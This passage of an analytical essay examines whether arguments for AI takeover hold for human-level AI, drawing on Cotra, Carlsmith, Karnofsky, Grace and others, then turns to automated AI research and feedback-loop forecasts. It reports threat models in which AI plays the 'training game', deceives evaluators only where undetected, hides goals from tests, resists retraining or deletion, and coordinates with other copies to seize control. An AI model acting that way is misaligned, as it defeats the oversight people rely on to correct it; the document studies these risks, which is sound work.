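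3. Alex comes to understand that it is a model in training and how its judges think. Cotra compares it to an associate at a law firm who knows that drinking with colleagues after work affects who makes partner. Magma can't easily keep this knowledge from Alex, because it wants Alex to do research on machine learning.
4. The judges make mistakes, so appearing good sometimes scores better than being good. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, an honest answer about how the solar system works would have scored worse than a false one.
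5. Magma looks for dishonest behaviour and penalises what it finds. Alex now scores best by being honest wherever Magma might catch a lie, and dishonest where a lie would pay and go unnoticed.

Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game". A model that follows it will pass Magma's tests, so Magma can no longer use them to learn the model's goals. Alex might care about reward itself, or about something that went along with reward early in training, such as finishing tasks quickly. It might even want to help people. With any of these goals, it would behave the same way in the laboratory, because that behavior would get the best scores.

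Cotra's account of misaligned goals works for human-level AI, because nothing in these five steps requires superintelligence. Students and office workers do much the same when they learn what a particular teacher or manager likes. Her account of the takeover, however, relies on AI that is beyond human level. Once Magma releases Alex, its copies do research that makes them cheaper to run and more capable, and they soon have a "virtual civilization" more advanced than ours. Events become too fast and unfamiliar for Magma's researchers to follow, so they can tell whether profits are rising, but not whether a particular decision was sensible. At some point Alex can get more reward by seizing control of the rewards than by pleasing the people who give them.

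The account of goals is also open to dispute. Grace agrees that training won't give an AI exactly the right values, but asks how big the error would be. She compares learning values to learning faces. A child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose, but machine learning systems that have seen many faces almost never do. If AI can learn values about as well as it learns faces, it might end up no further from a typical person's values than people are from one another.

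She concedes that this fails if training produces a system that only pretends to have the right values. Cotra expects that outcome because honesty can never score better than playing the training game. If Magma removed every situation in which dishonesty scores higher, the two would score equally, and training could produce either. Cotra thinks playing the game would still be more likely, but she doesn't defend that claim in the essay. Some people have suggested to her that honesty is simpler and therefore easier to learn. Karnofsky doubts that it is simpler, because many questions depend on values and judgment, and it can be hard to say what a truthful answer would be.

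Bostrom's premise holds however this dispute is resolved, because it requires only that goals *may* be misaligned, which is as true of human-level AI as of superintelligence. Estimating how likely a takeover is requires a stronger premise.

### Reasons to seek power

Controlling the world would help with almost any ambitious goal, yet hardly anyone tries to do it. Karnofsky says he knows many people who want to make a lot of money, and as far as he can tell none of them is trying to take over the world first. He explains that one person in a world of billions has no way to do it, and that at least some people would think it wrong even if they could. He expects neither reason to restrain the AIs he has in mind.

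The first explanation does apply to a single human-level AI, which has no better chance of world domination than a single accountant. Cotra reasons that AIs would attempt a takeover once the odds made it worth more to them than continuing to cooperate. If a failed attempt is worth nothing, the condition is:

chance of success × value of taking control > value of cooperating

Suppose an AI values taking control at 100, cooperating at 60, and a failed attempt to take control at 0. It needs a better than 60% chance of success before an attempt makes sense. One copy acting alone has almost no chance, so it should keep cooperating. Its chance improves only if it can expect many other AIs to join in.

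A single copy of a human-level AI could gain smaller amounts of power. More money, more computing time or a way to avoid replacement could help an AI of any ability that can plan ahead, though this may not be true for every goal. Bales and colleagues describe work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who examined several of the intermediate aims on lists like Bostrom's and concluded that only some of them plausibly help with most goals.

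Karnofsky's other explanation was that some people think taking over the world would be wrong. An AI might learn similar scruples. Cotra doesn't find this very reassuring. The copies of Alex would live under the almost total control of a group that doesn't share their values, and she argues that humans in that position wouldn't need to be psychopaths to revolt.

This assumes that the copies have strong enough goals of their own to care who controls them. Grace describes AIs that act like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. They plan strategically and forecast what competitors will do, but they don't look for strange new routes to profit, such as manipulating everyone's brains, because they weren't designed to. She notes that employers often prefer people who follow rules to people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Developers would have the same reason to prefer such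 AIs, unless more ambitious ones were much more useful.

The premise about power-seeking still holds for human-level AI when the power sought is modest. To seek control of the world, such an AI would also need an ambitious goal and enough likely allies.

### Hiding bad intentions

Spies and embezzlers hide their intentions for years, so an AI of human ability could too. It is harder to explain why nobody would have dealt with the problem by then, because if AI improves gradually, less capable models should try to deceive people first and do it badly.

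Carlsmith calls such failures "warning shots" and expects to see them. He compares them to children's lies, which adults spot easily, but warns that catching those is poor preparation for detecting lies by adults much smarter than oneself. This warning applies less to human-level AIs, because they would be about as clever as the people checking on them, and auditors and detectives regularly catch people of their own ability.

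Another of his points doesn't depend on superhuman ability. To want power, an AI has to understand what power would let it do. With the same sort of understanding, it may also see that people would catch and stop a clumsy attempt. If AIs come to understand both at about the same time, the period of clumsy attempts could be very short, even though their abilities rise smoothly.

A simple system can learn to look successful without being so. Karnofsky describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding it. The robot didn't need to understand that it was misleading anyone, so the example shows that training can reward appearances but not that a machine would plan to deceive.

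Cotra wrote in 2022 that the unintended behaviour researchers had seen by then was mostly harmless and easy to correct. People who feared a takeover treated it as a warning, while others were reassured that developers could fix it. She thought later evidence might be just as ambiguous. If researchers stop finding deception as models improve, training may have removed it, or the models may have learned to anticipate the tests.

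A large population of AIs has more chances than a single AI to reveal a hidden plan. If each of a million copies had an independent one-in-a-million chance of revealing it, the probability that at least one would do so would be about 63%. The chances wouldn't be independent, though, since copies of one model tend to behave alike in the same situation. This similarity helps developers, who can put one copy through thousands of different tests and learn something about all the others from a single lapse.

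Concealment therefore holds at human level if developers have failed to fix it in weaker systems, or never noticed it.

### Copies, rivals and the balance of power

No human-level AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage alone, so the premise that AI could gain one has to be about AIs as a group. Bales and colleagues note that large numbers of AIs might have that kind of power if they cooperated.

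Carlsmith argues that humans could lose power to many misaligned AIs that compete with one another, even if no single AI wins control. Chimpanzees are in a similar position, since they have no say in how people run the world even though no one person or institution rules it. The comparison depends on people being much more capable than chimpanzees. Human-level AIs would not have that advantage over people, so they would need to combine their efforts to win a conflict.

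Carlsmith thinks copies of one model might coordinate and share information much more effectively than groups of people can. The copies share the same weights, the numbers that developers set during training and that determine how a model responds. Each copy could therefore make a good guess at what another would do, even without contacting it.

Sharing weights doesn't guarantee sharing a goal, because each copy might care only about its own task. Cotra's story suggests why copies with different goals might still revolt together. If humans can retrain or delete any of them, they all have some reason to end human control. But a developer could offer to reward any copy that reported the others. Cotra mentions a family of training methods based on this idea that give copies an incentive to expose each other's lies. She thinks these methods would need a lot of care before anyone could rely on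 them, since the copies might find it more rewarding to cover for each other.

A fault in training could give every copy of an AI the same aim, but the copies would also tend to overlook the same flaws in a plan. If investigators found a question that led one copy to reveal its intentions, they could try it on the rest.

In practice, the AIs would belong to many companies and governments. This gives rise to the balance-of-power objection, which is that AIs with different goals would keep one another in check, so no group of them could defeat everyone else. Karnofsky accepts that this might happen but says that relying on it would make him very nervous. He has two replies:

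- AIs from different developers might have similar aims, because the developers use similar training methods. For example, they might all seek digital records of human approval.
- AIs with different aims might still defeat humanity together and then divide up the world, either by agreement or by fighting over it. They might find it easier to check and enforce agreements with each other than with humans, and people would be unlikely to accept the radical changes that some AIs might want.

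The first reply resembles Amodei's point about similar training methods and has the same weakness, since AIs with similar aims can still be rivals. They would be on the same side if they all wanted to maximize the total recorded approval in the world, but that requires a more specific claim about what training produces.

The second reply describes a possible alliance but does not explain why AIs would join it. A human-level AI might need access to another AI's weights to check its promises properly, and companies try to keep weights secret. It would also have to trust its allies not to turn on it after they won. Humans could compete for its support by offering it a safe position under human law, since they control the data centres and the electricity supply. An AI might prefer that to fighting a war alongside AIs it does not know. But humans would have to keep their side of the bargain, and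 an AI might doubt that they would if it had read about how people treat their tools.

Carlsmith adds that AIs trying to take power would probably face stronger defences than exist today, including better ways to detect misbehaviour and some defences that use AI. But he thinks humans would be in a precarious position if nearly all the most capable systems were misaligned and drove most scientific and economic growth. There would then be few trustworthy AIs to counter them.

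Replacing one superintelligence with many human-level AIs most weakens the premise that AI would gain a decisive advantage. For that premise to hold, AIs with different owners, and possibly different goals, would have to side with one another over humans and organise a revolt before anyone stopped them.

### Learning from failures

Bostrom says there will be only one chance because the first dangerous system is also unbeatable. Human-level AIs wouldn't be unbeatable at first. One might steal money from a bank, and investigators would trace the theft. The developer could then retrain the model, other companies could check theirs for the same fault, and governments could pass new laws.

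Carlsmith thinks responses like these could well be enough to avert a catastrophe. People have held back from technologies before. Nuclear accidents helped lead countries such as the United States to use much less nuclear power, and hardly anyone pursues human cloning, mainly for ethical reasons.

The opposing argument is that people may see the faults and still not fix them. In Karnofsky's example, companies deploy AIs throughout the world, and some of the AIs embezzle money. The companies penalise embezzlement in training and shut down the models that did it. This removes some bad behaviour, but it also favours AIs that are better at avoiding detection. Accidents become rarer, and most people conclude that AI is getting safer.

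Cotra makes the same point about failed attempts to seize control. If Magma gives Alex a large negative reward for trying, Alex may learn never to try, or to wait for an opportunity when it can't fail. Alex would behave the same way in both cases until such an opportunity arose, and Magma can't safely create a real one to find out which lesson Alex learned.

Carlsmith adds that cautious developers may know about a fault and still face pressure from less cautious ones to keep using the system. He compares this to climate change, which people still haven't solved even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus about warming in the 1980s.

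All of this makes it doubtful that trial and error would work, but it doesn't show that people would get only one try. They would have many chances to correct human-level AI, and the investigators would be about as clever as the systems they investigate. Anyone making the argument therefore needs to show that people would waste those chances.

The argument also needs to show that a defeat would be permanent. Carlsmith considers a case where an AI has hidden so many copies of itself that people couldn't remove them all without something as extreme as shutting down the internet, and might choose to share power with it instead. He thinks the situation would already be dire, because an AI with long-term goals would have reason to keep increasing its power. But humans would not yet have lost, and a population of AIs no more capable than humans would have to keep winning to make the defeat permanent.

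### Carlsmith's version of the argument

Carlsmith's report is the most careful attempt to argue for takeover risk without assuming superintelligence. He begins with AI systems that meet three conditions:

- **Advanced capability.** They outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that brings significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
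- **Agentic planning.** They make and carry out plans to reach objectives, using a model of how the world works. The Go program AlphaGo does this, but a thermostat doesn't.
- **Strategic awareness.** Their model of the world covers what they could gain from power over humans. They can judge what would happen if they had more computing power, or if they tried to stop people from turning them off, about as well as humans can. AlphaGo fails here because it models only the Go board.

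Carlsmith says these conditions don't require superintelligence, AGI or even human-level AI, because a system could meet them while being poor at many other things. He also avoids starting from transformative AI. An AI that took power from all humans would have transformed the world, but he points out that this transformation would be the result he is trying to predict, not its cause.

The planning and strategic awareness conditions require no more than human ability. The capability condition requires more, since the systems must outperform the *best* humans at something that matters. A population of AI systems at the level of average professionals wouldn't meet it unless they worked well enough as a group to count as one system. Carlsmith also deliberately makes his conditions easy to meet, and warns that some systems that meet them might not be very threatening, even collectively.

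From there Carlsmith argues in six steps, giving each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, about the same steps. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives their combined answers.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
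|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
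| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied together | about 5% | about 0.2% |

When the superforecasters estimated the overall probability directly, they put it at 1%. Carlsmith called his figures unstable, and plausible changes to them gave results from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

The superforecasters thought it would be harder to build safe systems than Carlsmith did. They disagreed with him much more about whether dangerous systems would defeat humanity, which they considered eight times less likely than he did. So they accepted the claim about misalignment, which is the strongest of the premises when applied to human-level AI, but doubted the claim about power, which is the weakest. Carlsmith says their written arguments didn't persuade him much, though he became somewhat more sceptical of his own view. He also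 regards the last step of the argument as largely a question of ethics, where skill at forecasting may not help.

By November 2025 Carlsmith was more worried. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he writes that the technology AI companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying the future of the human species. He attributes his pessimism mainly to the difficulty of controlling superintelligence. He thinks that unless people get lucky, they will have to rely on less capable AIs to solve that problem quickly, without being able to learn by experiencing the worst failures. This later estimate therefore isn't evidence about AI that stays at human level.

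The same is true of a prominent warning from 2026. In a lecture in Toronto that November, Christiano said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AIs with goals of their own would be in charge, and anyone who objected would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He put the risk for the coming year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published the same month, he gave a one-in-three chance that within a year there could be AI powerful enough to overthrow the government if nobody slows down. That figure is higher because an AI able to overthrow a government might not try. But the AI he describes to Patel is a superintelligence, built during an intelligence explosion.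 Although Christiano is one of the writers who made the case for gradual progress, his most urgent warning isn't about large numbers of human-level copies.

For AI that stays at human level, the verdicts on Bostrom's premises are:

| Premise | Verdict | Reason, or what it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI greatly exceeds humans in nearly all domains | Fails | The assumption rules it out for each AI, and a group is superior only if its members work well together |
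| 2. It does so suddenly | Fails | Only the number of AIs can jump |
| 3. Its goals may be misaligned | Holds | Training can reward the appearance of good behaviour at any level of ability |
| 4. Most goals give it reason to seek power | Holds with an added premise | Modest power helps most planners, but seeking world control takes an ambitious goal and enough likely allies |
| 5. It can hide its goals until it is strong | Holds with an added premise | Developers must have missed or failed to fix concealment in weaker systems |
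| 6. It gains a decisive strategic advantage | Fails for one AI, holds for a group with an added premise | Enough AIs must coordinate against humans, probably across rival owners |
| 7. The result is permanent, with no second try | "No second try" fails, permanence holds with an added premise | People must fail to correct early faults, and the AIs must then be able to stop humans from recovering |

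## Automated AI research as the step to superintelligence

AIs that could do any skilled job at a computer could also do AI research, so they might not stay at human level for long. Many writers on AI risk rely on this argument and consider an AI as good as a professional researcher dangerous mainly because of what it would build next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the complete version of this process, in which an AI designs and develops its own successor without human help, recursive self-improvement. Anthropic says it has not reached that point and that recursive self-improvement is "not inevitable", but warns that it might increase the risk of humans losing control.

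AI already helps with AI research, but that alone doesn't lead to superintelligence. Research would have to speed up a great deal and stay fast long enough to take AI from human level to far beyond it.

### The research feedback loop

Better AI does AI research faster, which yields better AI sooner. Writers often model this research feedback loop with an equation from the economics of innovation:

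growth rate of S = k × E^λ × S^(−β)

S is the level of AI software. If S doubles, developers can get the same capability from half as much computing power. E is research effort, and k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress. λ is probably below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder progress becomes as software improves and researchers use up the easy ideas.

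This has much the same structure as Bostrom's equation, in which optimization power drives progress and recalcitrance slows it. The newer version makes it clearer what someone would have to measure.

While humans do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software provides more or better researchers on the same chips. In the simplest version, hardware stays fixed and E rises in proportion to S, which gives:

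growth rate of S = k × S^(λ − β)

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, explains that a positive feedback loop produces accelerating growth only under certain conditions. When AI does all the research, software growth accelerates only if the ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1. If r is exactly 1, software keeps doubling at a steady pace. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

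Suppose the first doubling takes six months. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before, so the second takes about 5.6 months and the third 5.2. With λ = 1 and β = 1/3, r is 3 and each doubling takes 63% as long, so the second takes 3.8 months and the tenth about three days.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
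|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 141% | 37 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 100% | 5 years |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 93% | 3 years 9 months |
| 1 | 1/3 | 3 | 63% | 16 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. Over the first few years, it therefore matters less whether r is slightly above or below 1 than whether it is near 1 or near 3. At r = 1.2, progress over four years would be only a little faster than steady doubling.

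When r is above 1, the equation also predicts infinitely good software after a finite time, about seven and a half years in the slower of the accelerating cases. That is impossible, so growth must eventually level off. The limit on how good software can get determines whether this happens before or after superintelligence, and Davidson calls his estimates of that limit especially speculative.

### Estimates of r

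In principle, researchers can estimate r from the past by comparing how often software doubled with how often research effort doubled. If a field's effort doubled three times while its software doubled four times, r would be about 1.3. But it is hard to decide what to count as effort. If the field's computers grew faster than its staff, and experiments matter as much as people, effort might have doubled six times. In that case r would be about 0.67, and the forecast would change from acceleration to slowdown.

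In 2025 work for Forethought, Davidson and Thomas Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They used a distribution that is uniform on a logarithmic scale, which implies a probability of about 58% that r exceeds 1. They estimated about a 60% chance that automated research would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten.

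Davidson also predicted a fast transition in his 2023 study for Open Philanthropy. According to Astral Codex Ten, he expected about three years to pass between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. In his model, companies can also spend more on computing, so the forecast doesn't depend on software alone.

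### Three accounts of the step

Aschenbrenner's version is among the fastest. He expects automated researchers to compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less, which he counts as at least a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. This is a stronger claim than that r exceeds 1, because it requires research to run about ten times as fast as before almost from the start. Davidson and Houlden considered that possible but unlikely.

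*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents the step as a story divided into milestones. Its *Timelines Forecast* defines the first, the superhuman coder, as an AI that a company could run, on 5% of its computing budget, as 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Together, the agents would do 900 times as much coding as the engineering team would if every engineer were as good as the best one. The definition doesn't include choosing which experiments to run, which comes with a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher.

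In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimated that superintelligence would follow about a year later, with wide error margins, even without an increase in the computing power used for training. The group considered 2027 the most likely single year for the scenario, though their median dates were somewhat later. At the end of 2025 they published a new model that predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than before, largely because they now expected AI to speed up research less before full automation.

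The forecast also assumes that very strong coding agents will mature into research agents that understand experiments better. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* identifies this as one of a few key assumptions.

Cotra's scale makes it possible to describe how far AI has got without assuming what comes next. In Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, the test is what would happen to a field if all the humans, or all the AIs, stopped working:

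- **Adequacy:** the AIs could make some progress on their own, however slowly.
- **Parity:** losing the AIs would slow the field more than losing the humans.
- **Supremacy:** the field would speed up if the humans left.

Suppose a laboratory makes 100 units of progress a month. If it would make one unit without its human staff, its AIs have reached adequacy. If it would make 45 units without the humans and 40 without the AIs, the AIs have reached parity. If it would make 101 units without the humans, the AIs have reached supremacy, as computers have in chess. Farming machinery hasn't reached adequacy, because tractors and combine harvesters need human operators.

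In April 2026, Cotra thought that AI had probably not reached adequacy at AI research, although she wouldn't have been totally shocked if it had. She expected adequacy within a couple of years and thought parity might take a couple more years after that. *ESNI Tasks Unlock AI's Iterative Superpowers*, an online summary of a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives early 2030 as her date for parity. The original post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, about twice its earlier figure. Cotra applies the same scale to AI production, which covers chip factories and power plants.

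The milestones on this scale don't all support the same conclusion. In the equation, research effort can rise in proportion to software, which is possible only if the work no longer depends on people. At parity, humans may still be better than AIs at many important tasks. If those tasks delay the rest, a laboratory could pass parity and still be limited by how quickly its staff can work.

### Limits on experiments

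AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Suppose labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so that research effort is the square root of their product. If the number of chips is fixed, doubling AI labour raises effort by only 41%. Growth then accelerates only if r is above 2.

With the limit on experiments, each doubling at r = 1.2 takes 15% longer than the last, so the loop slows down. At r = 3 the loop still accelerates, but each doubling takes 89% as long as the one before, compared with 63% without the limit.

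The usual reply is that better software reduces the computing each experiment needs. If training a test model takes half as much computing, the same chips can run twice as many tests. If the computing needed for every experiment fell by the same factor that S rose, the original condition would apply again and r would only have to exceed 1. This is plausible for small experiments but less so for discoveries that show up only in the largest models, because companies tend to use the computing they save to make those models even larger.

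AIs could also choose their experiments better, or think longer before running them. Aschenbrenner accepts that limited computing power, the need for human help and the growing difficulty of finding new algorithms are plausible bottlenecks. Situational Awareness concludes that none of these seems "sufficient to definitively slow things down". As the equation shows, that judgment depends heavily on several uncertain quantities.

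### Thorstad and the problem of harder ideas

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the claim that AI would improve at an accelerating rate for long enough to leave humans far behind. He thinks a claim this strong needs very good evidence, and that Bostrom and other defenders haven't provided it.

One of his arguments is that good ideas become harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip doubled at a fairly steady rate for decades, but by one well-known estimate, each doubling eventually took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. If AI research is similar, a growing number of AI researchers might produce only steady progress. He adds that any slow part of the process can hold up the rest, and that hardware can't improve forever.

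Another argument is that large improvements in computing often produce modest improvements in performance. Computers have become vastly more powerful, while results in areas such as chess and weather prediction have improved at a roughly constant rate. A thousandfold gain in efficiency might therefore make an AI much less than a thousand times as intelligent, though it is unclear what "a thousand times as intelligent" would mean.

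The equation already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, through β. The chip example is also less damaging than it sounds, because semiconductor researchers didn't multiply every time chips improved, whereas automated AI researchers would. So Thorstad's argument shows that acceleration isn't automatic, but doesn't settle whether r is above or below 1.

His point about performance is harder to answer, partly because it depends on the units. Chess ratings rise by a fixed number of points each time computing power doubles, which looks like slow progress. But every 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating soon makes a player almost unbeatable. Nobody has a comparable scale for general intelligence. The equation predicts only how efficient software becomes, so a further argument is needed to connect that efficiency with the ability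 to outwit governments.

### Tasks that resist automation

Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that can't be sped up limit how fast the whole can go. *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a forum discussion, applies this law to AI research. Research can become at most 100 times as fast if AI can't speed up 1% of the work, and at most ten times as fast if it can't speed up 10%.

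These limits would allow Aschenbrenner's decade of progress in a year, but research would come close to them only if AI made everything else almost instantaneous. If AI made 90% of the work ten times as fast and the rest stayed the same, research overall would speed up about fivefold. According to the same discussion, superhuman skill in one part of research, such as choosing excellent experiments, could partly make up for slowness in another.

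Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then researchers at Epoch AI, took this objection further in 2025. They argued that research requires many abilities besides abstract reasoning, and that by the time AI could do all of it, AI would already have automated much of the rest of the economy. In *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D*, Ho proposes a way to check this. He lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. The list is modelled on O*NET, a US database of the tasks people do at work. Such a list would show whether AI is making progress on the last few tasks, which an average score can hide.

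The last research tasks to be automated may be those where good work is hard to tell from bad. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) models two kinds of judgment that researchers need. One is predicting which small-scale results will still hold in a large model, which a company can check by training the large model. The other is knowing whether a better test score reflects anything of real value. If both improve equally fast, the forecast is AI that beats top experts at virtually everything by June 2027. If the second improves only a sixth as fast, the date is 20 months later, in February 2029, which is still little more than two years away.

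### METR's measurements at Anthropic

Until late 2026, most of this debate was about a feedback loop that nobody had clearly observed. The best evidence that it has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on computing, staffing and unreleased models.

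Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's analysis of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

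The figure depends on how METR made the comparison. Other reasonable choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores might have been too low, or that other developers had tuned their models more closely to the tests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. He also reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck for the next year.

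Outsiders can't check the finding about bottlenecks. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the removed evidence includes the analysis of bottlenecks. So the public can see good evidence that research has sped up, but very little of the evidence about whether the speed-up will continue.

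Doubling the rate of AI progress may require researchers to work far more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) works this out in four steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

1. Progress in AI comes from better software and from more computing. If computing keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve more than twice as fast to double the total, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share in it, she uses 2 to 3 times.
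2. Software research needs both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and the supply of experiments hasn't sped up, labour must increase by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour.
4. The total may be about ten times, though she considers this very uncertain.

She compares this to researchers experiencing ten days for every day outside. Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, which is close to her figure. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and METR (2026) had already found in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff gave little evidence about overall risk.

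METR's finding isn't enough to estimate r. A laboratory could double its speed when AI first becomes useful, then slow down because r is below 1. Anthropic was also adding computers throughout the period, whereas the simple model holds hardware fixed. Estimating r would require a series of such measurements and a way to separate the effects of software from those of new chips.

The AI 2027 forecasters nevertheless changed their minds sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of their scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this milestone roughly as the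 point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028.

The group's simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, so the forecast doesn't depend on one model. But the extrapolations all assume that recent trends, which cover only a short period, will last at least several more months. The group also couldn't settle on why its own model had been so wrong.

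### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

If computing power for experiments is scarce, it matters how much a researcher learns from each one. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured this with eight open-ended research tasks. The AI being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. The coding agent was the same for every AI tested, so differences in coding skill didn't affect the comparison. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on an advanced chip or 120 hours of elapsed time.

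Twenty-four human experts attempted the tasks, with at least two on each, and the best human attempt set the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same scores while being 2.3 times as compute-efficient (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

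The result weakens the objection about experiments, because a laboratory whose researchers need half as much computing can in effect run twice as many experiments. But the models' *final* scores have kept doubling about every 14.6 months, with no such acceleration. The newest models seem to reach a good result much sooner without reaching a much better one, and superintelligence would presumably require results that human experts don't reach at all. TasteVal also supplies the problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can pick one worth solving.

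### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has committed to a threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra describes it, the threshold is met when AI capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to that progress, and the automation of research is plausibly the cause.

In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a private version of the document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said it was more likely to be too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR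 agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. After reading the November assessment, Cotra thought that Anthropic had passed its threshold.

Cotra reports that in early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Expected acceleration is enough to meet it, so the statement is partly a forecast and doesn't independently confirm METR's measurement. It is still significant that a company preparing to sell shares told investors the acceleration might be this close.

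### What the step does to the takeover argument

An argument that includes the feedback loop can begin with AI that merely matches human researchers, but if the danger comes from what that AI builds, the conclusion still depends on superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability. Bostrom reached superintelligence by a similar route, through a "crossover" point where AI does most of the work of improving itself. The revised argument has better data and a less dramatic beginning, but it still relies on the older argument's central claim.

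Doubt that automated AI research would lead to superintelligence therefore lowers the estimated risk. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance that AI will automate AI research by some date, a 50% chance that this soon leads to superintelligence, and a 40% chance that superintelligence then takes over. The risk by this route is 18%. If the second probability is 10% instead, the risk falls to 3.6%. Evidence that AI can do a researcher's job raises only the first probability.

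Disagreement about AI risk is increasingly about that middle figure. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who aren't very worried expect AGI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the world. People with this view can accept nearly every forecast about the remote worker and still reject the argument for takeover.

Success at AI research might also not extend to other tasks. An AI could become superhuman at improving algorithms while remaining ordinary at diplomacy or military planning, especially if it can learn those skills only through real-world practice. Lifland and colleagues allow for this by forecasting the superhuman researcher separately from AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. A superhuman researcher might find ways to train the missing skills, but proponents of the argument also have to show this.

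If the loop runs fast, it restores other parts of Bostrom's argument that are weaker for human-level AI. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. Its software is about 1.4 times as good as the rival's if software doubles every six months, but eight times as good if software doubles every month. An ordinary commercial lead could therefore become something like a decisive strategic advantage without any break in the trend. People would also have less time to learn from early failures, because the AI they had studied would soon be obsolete.

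The loop also makes misalignment at human level more dangerous, because a misaligned AI researcher could influence the goals of the next system. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that letting a misaligned one carry out recursive self-improvement would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. On this account, human-level AIs could endanger humanity without defeating anyone or organising a revolt, just by continuing to do their jobs while people trusted them to build their successors.

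## Whether economic transformation implies loss of control

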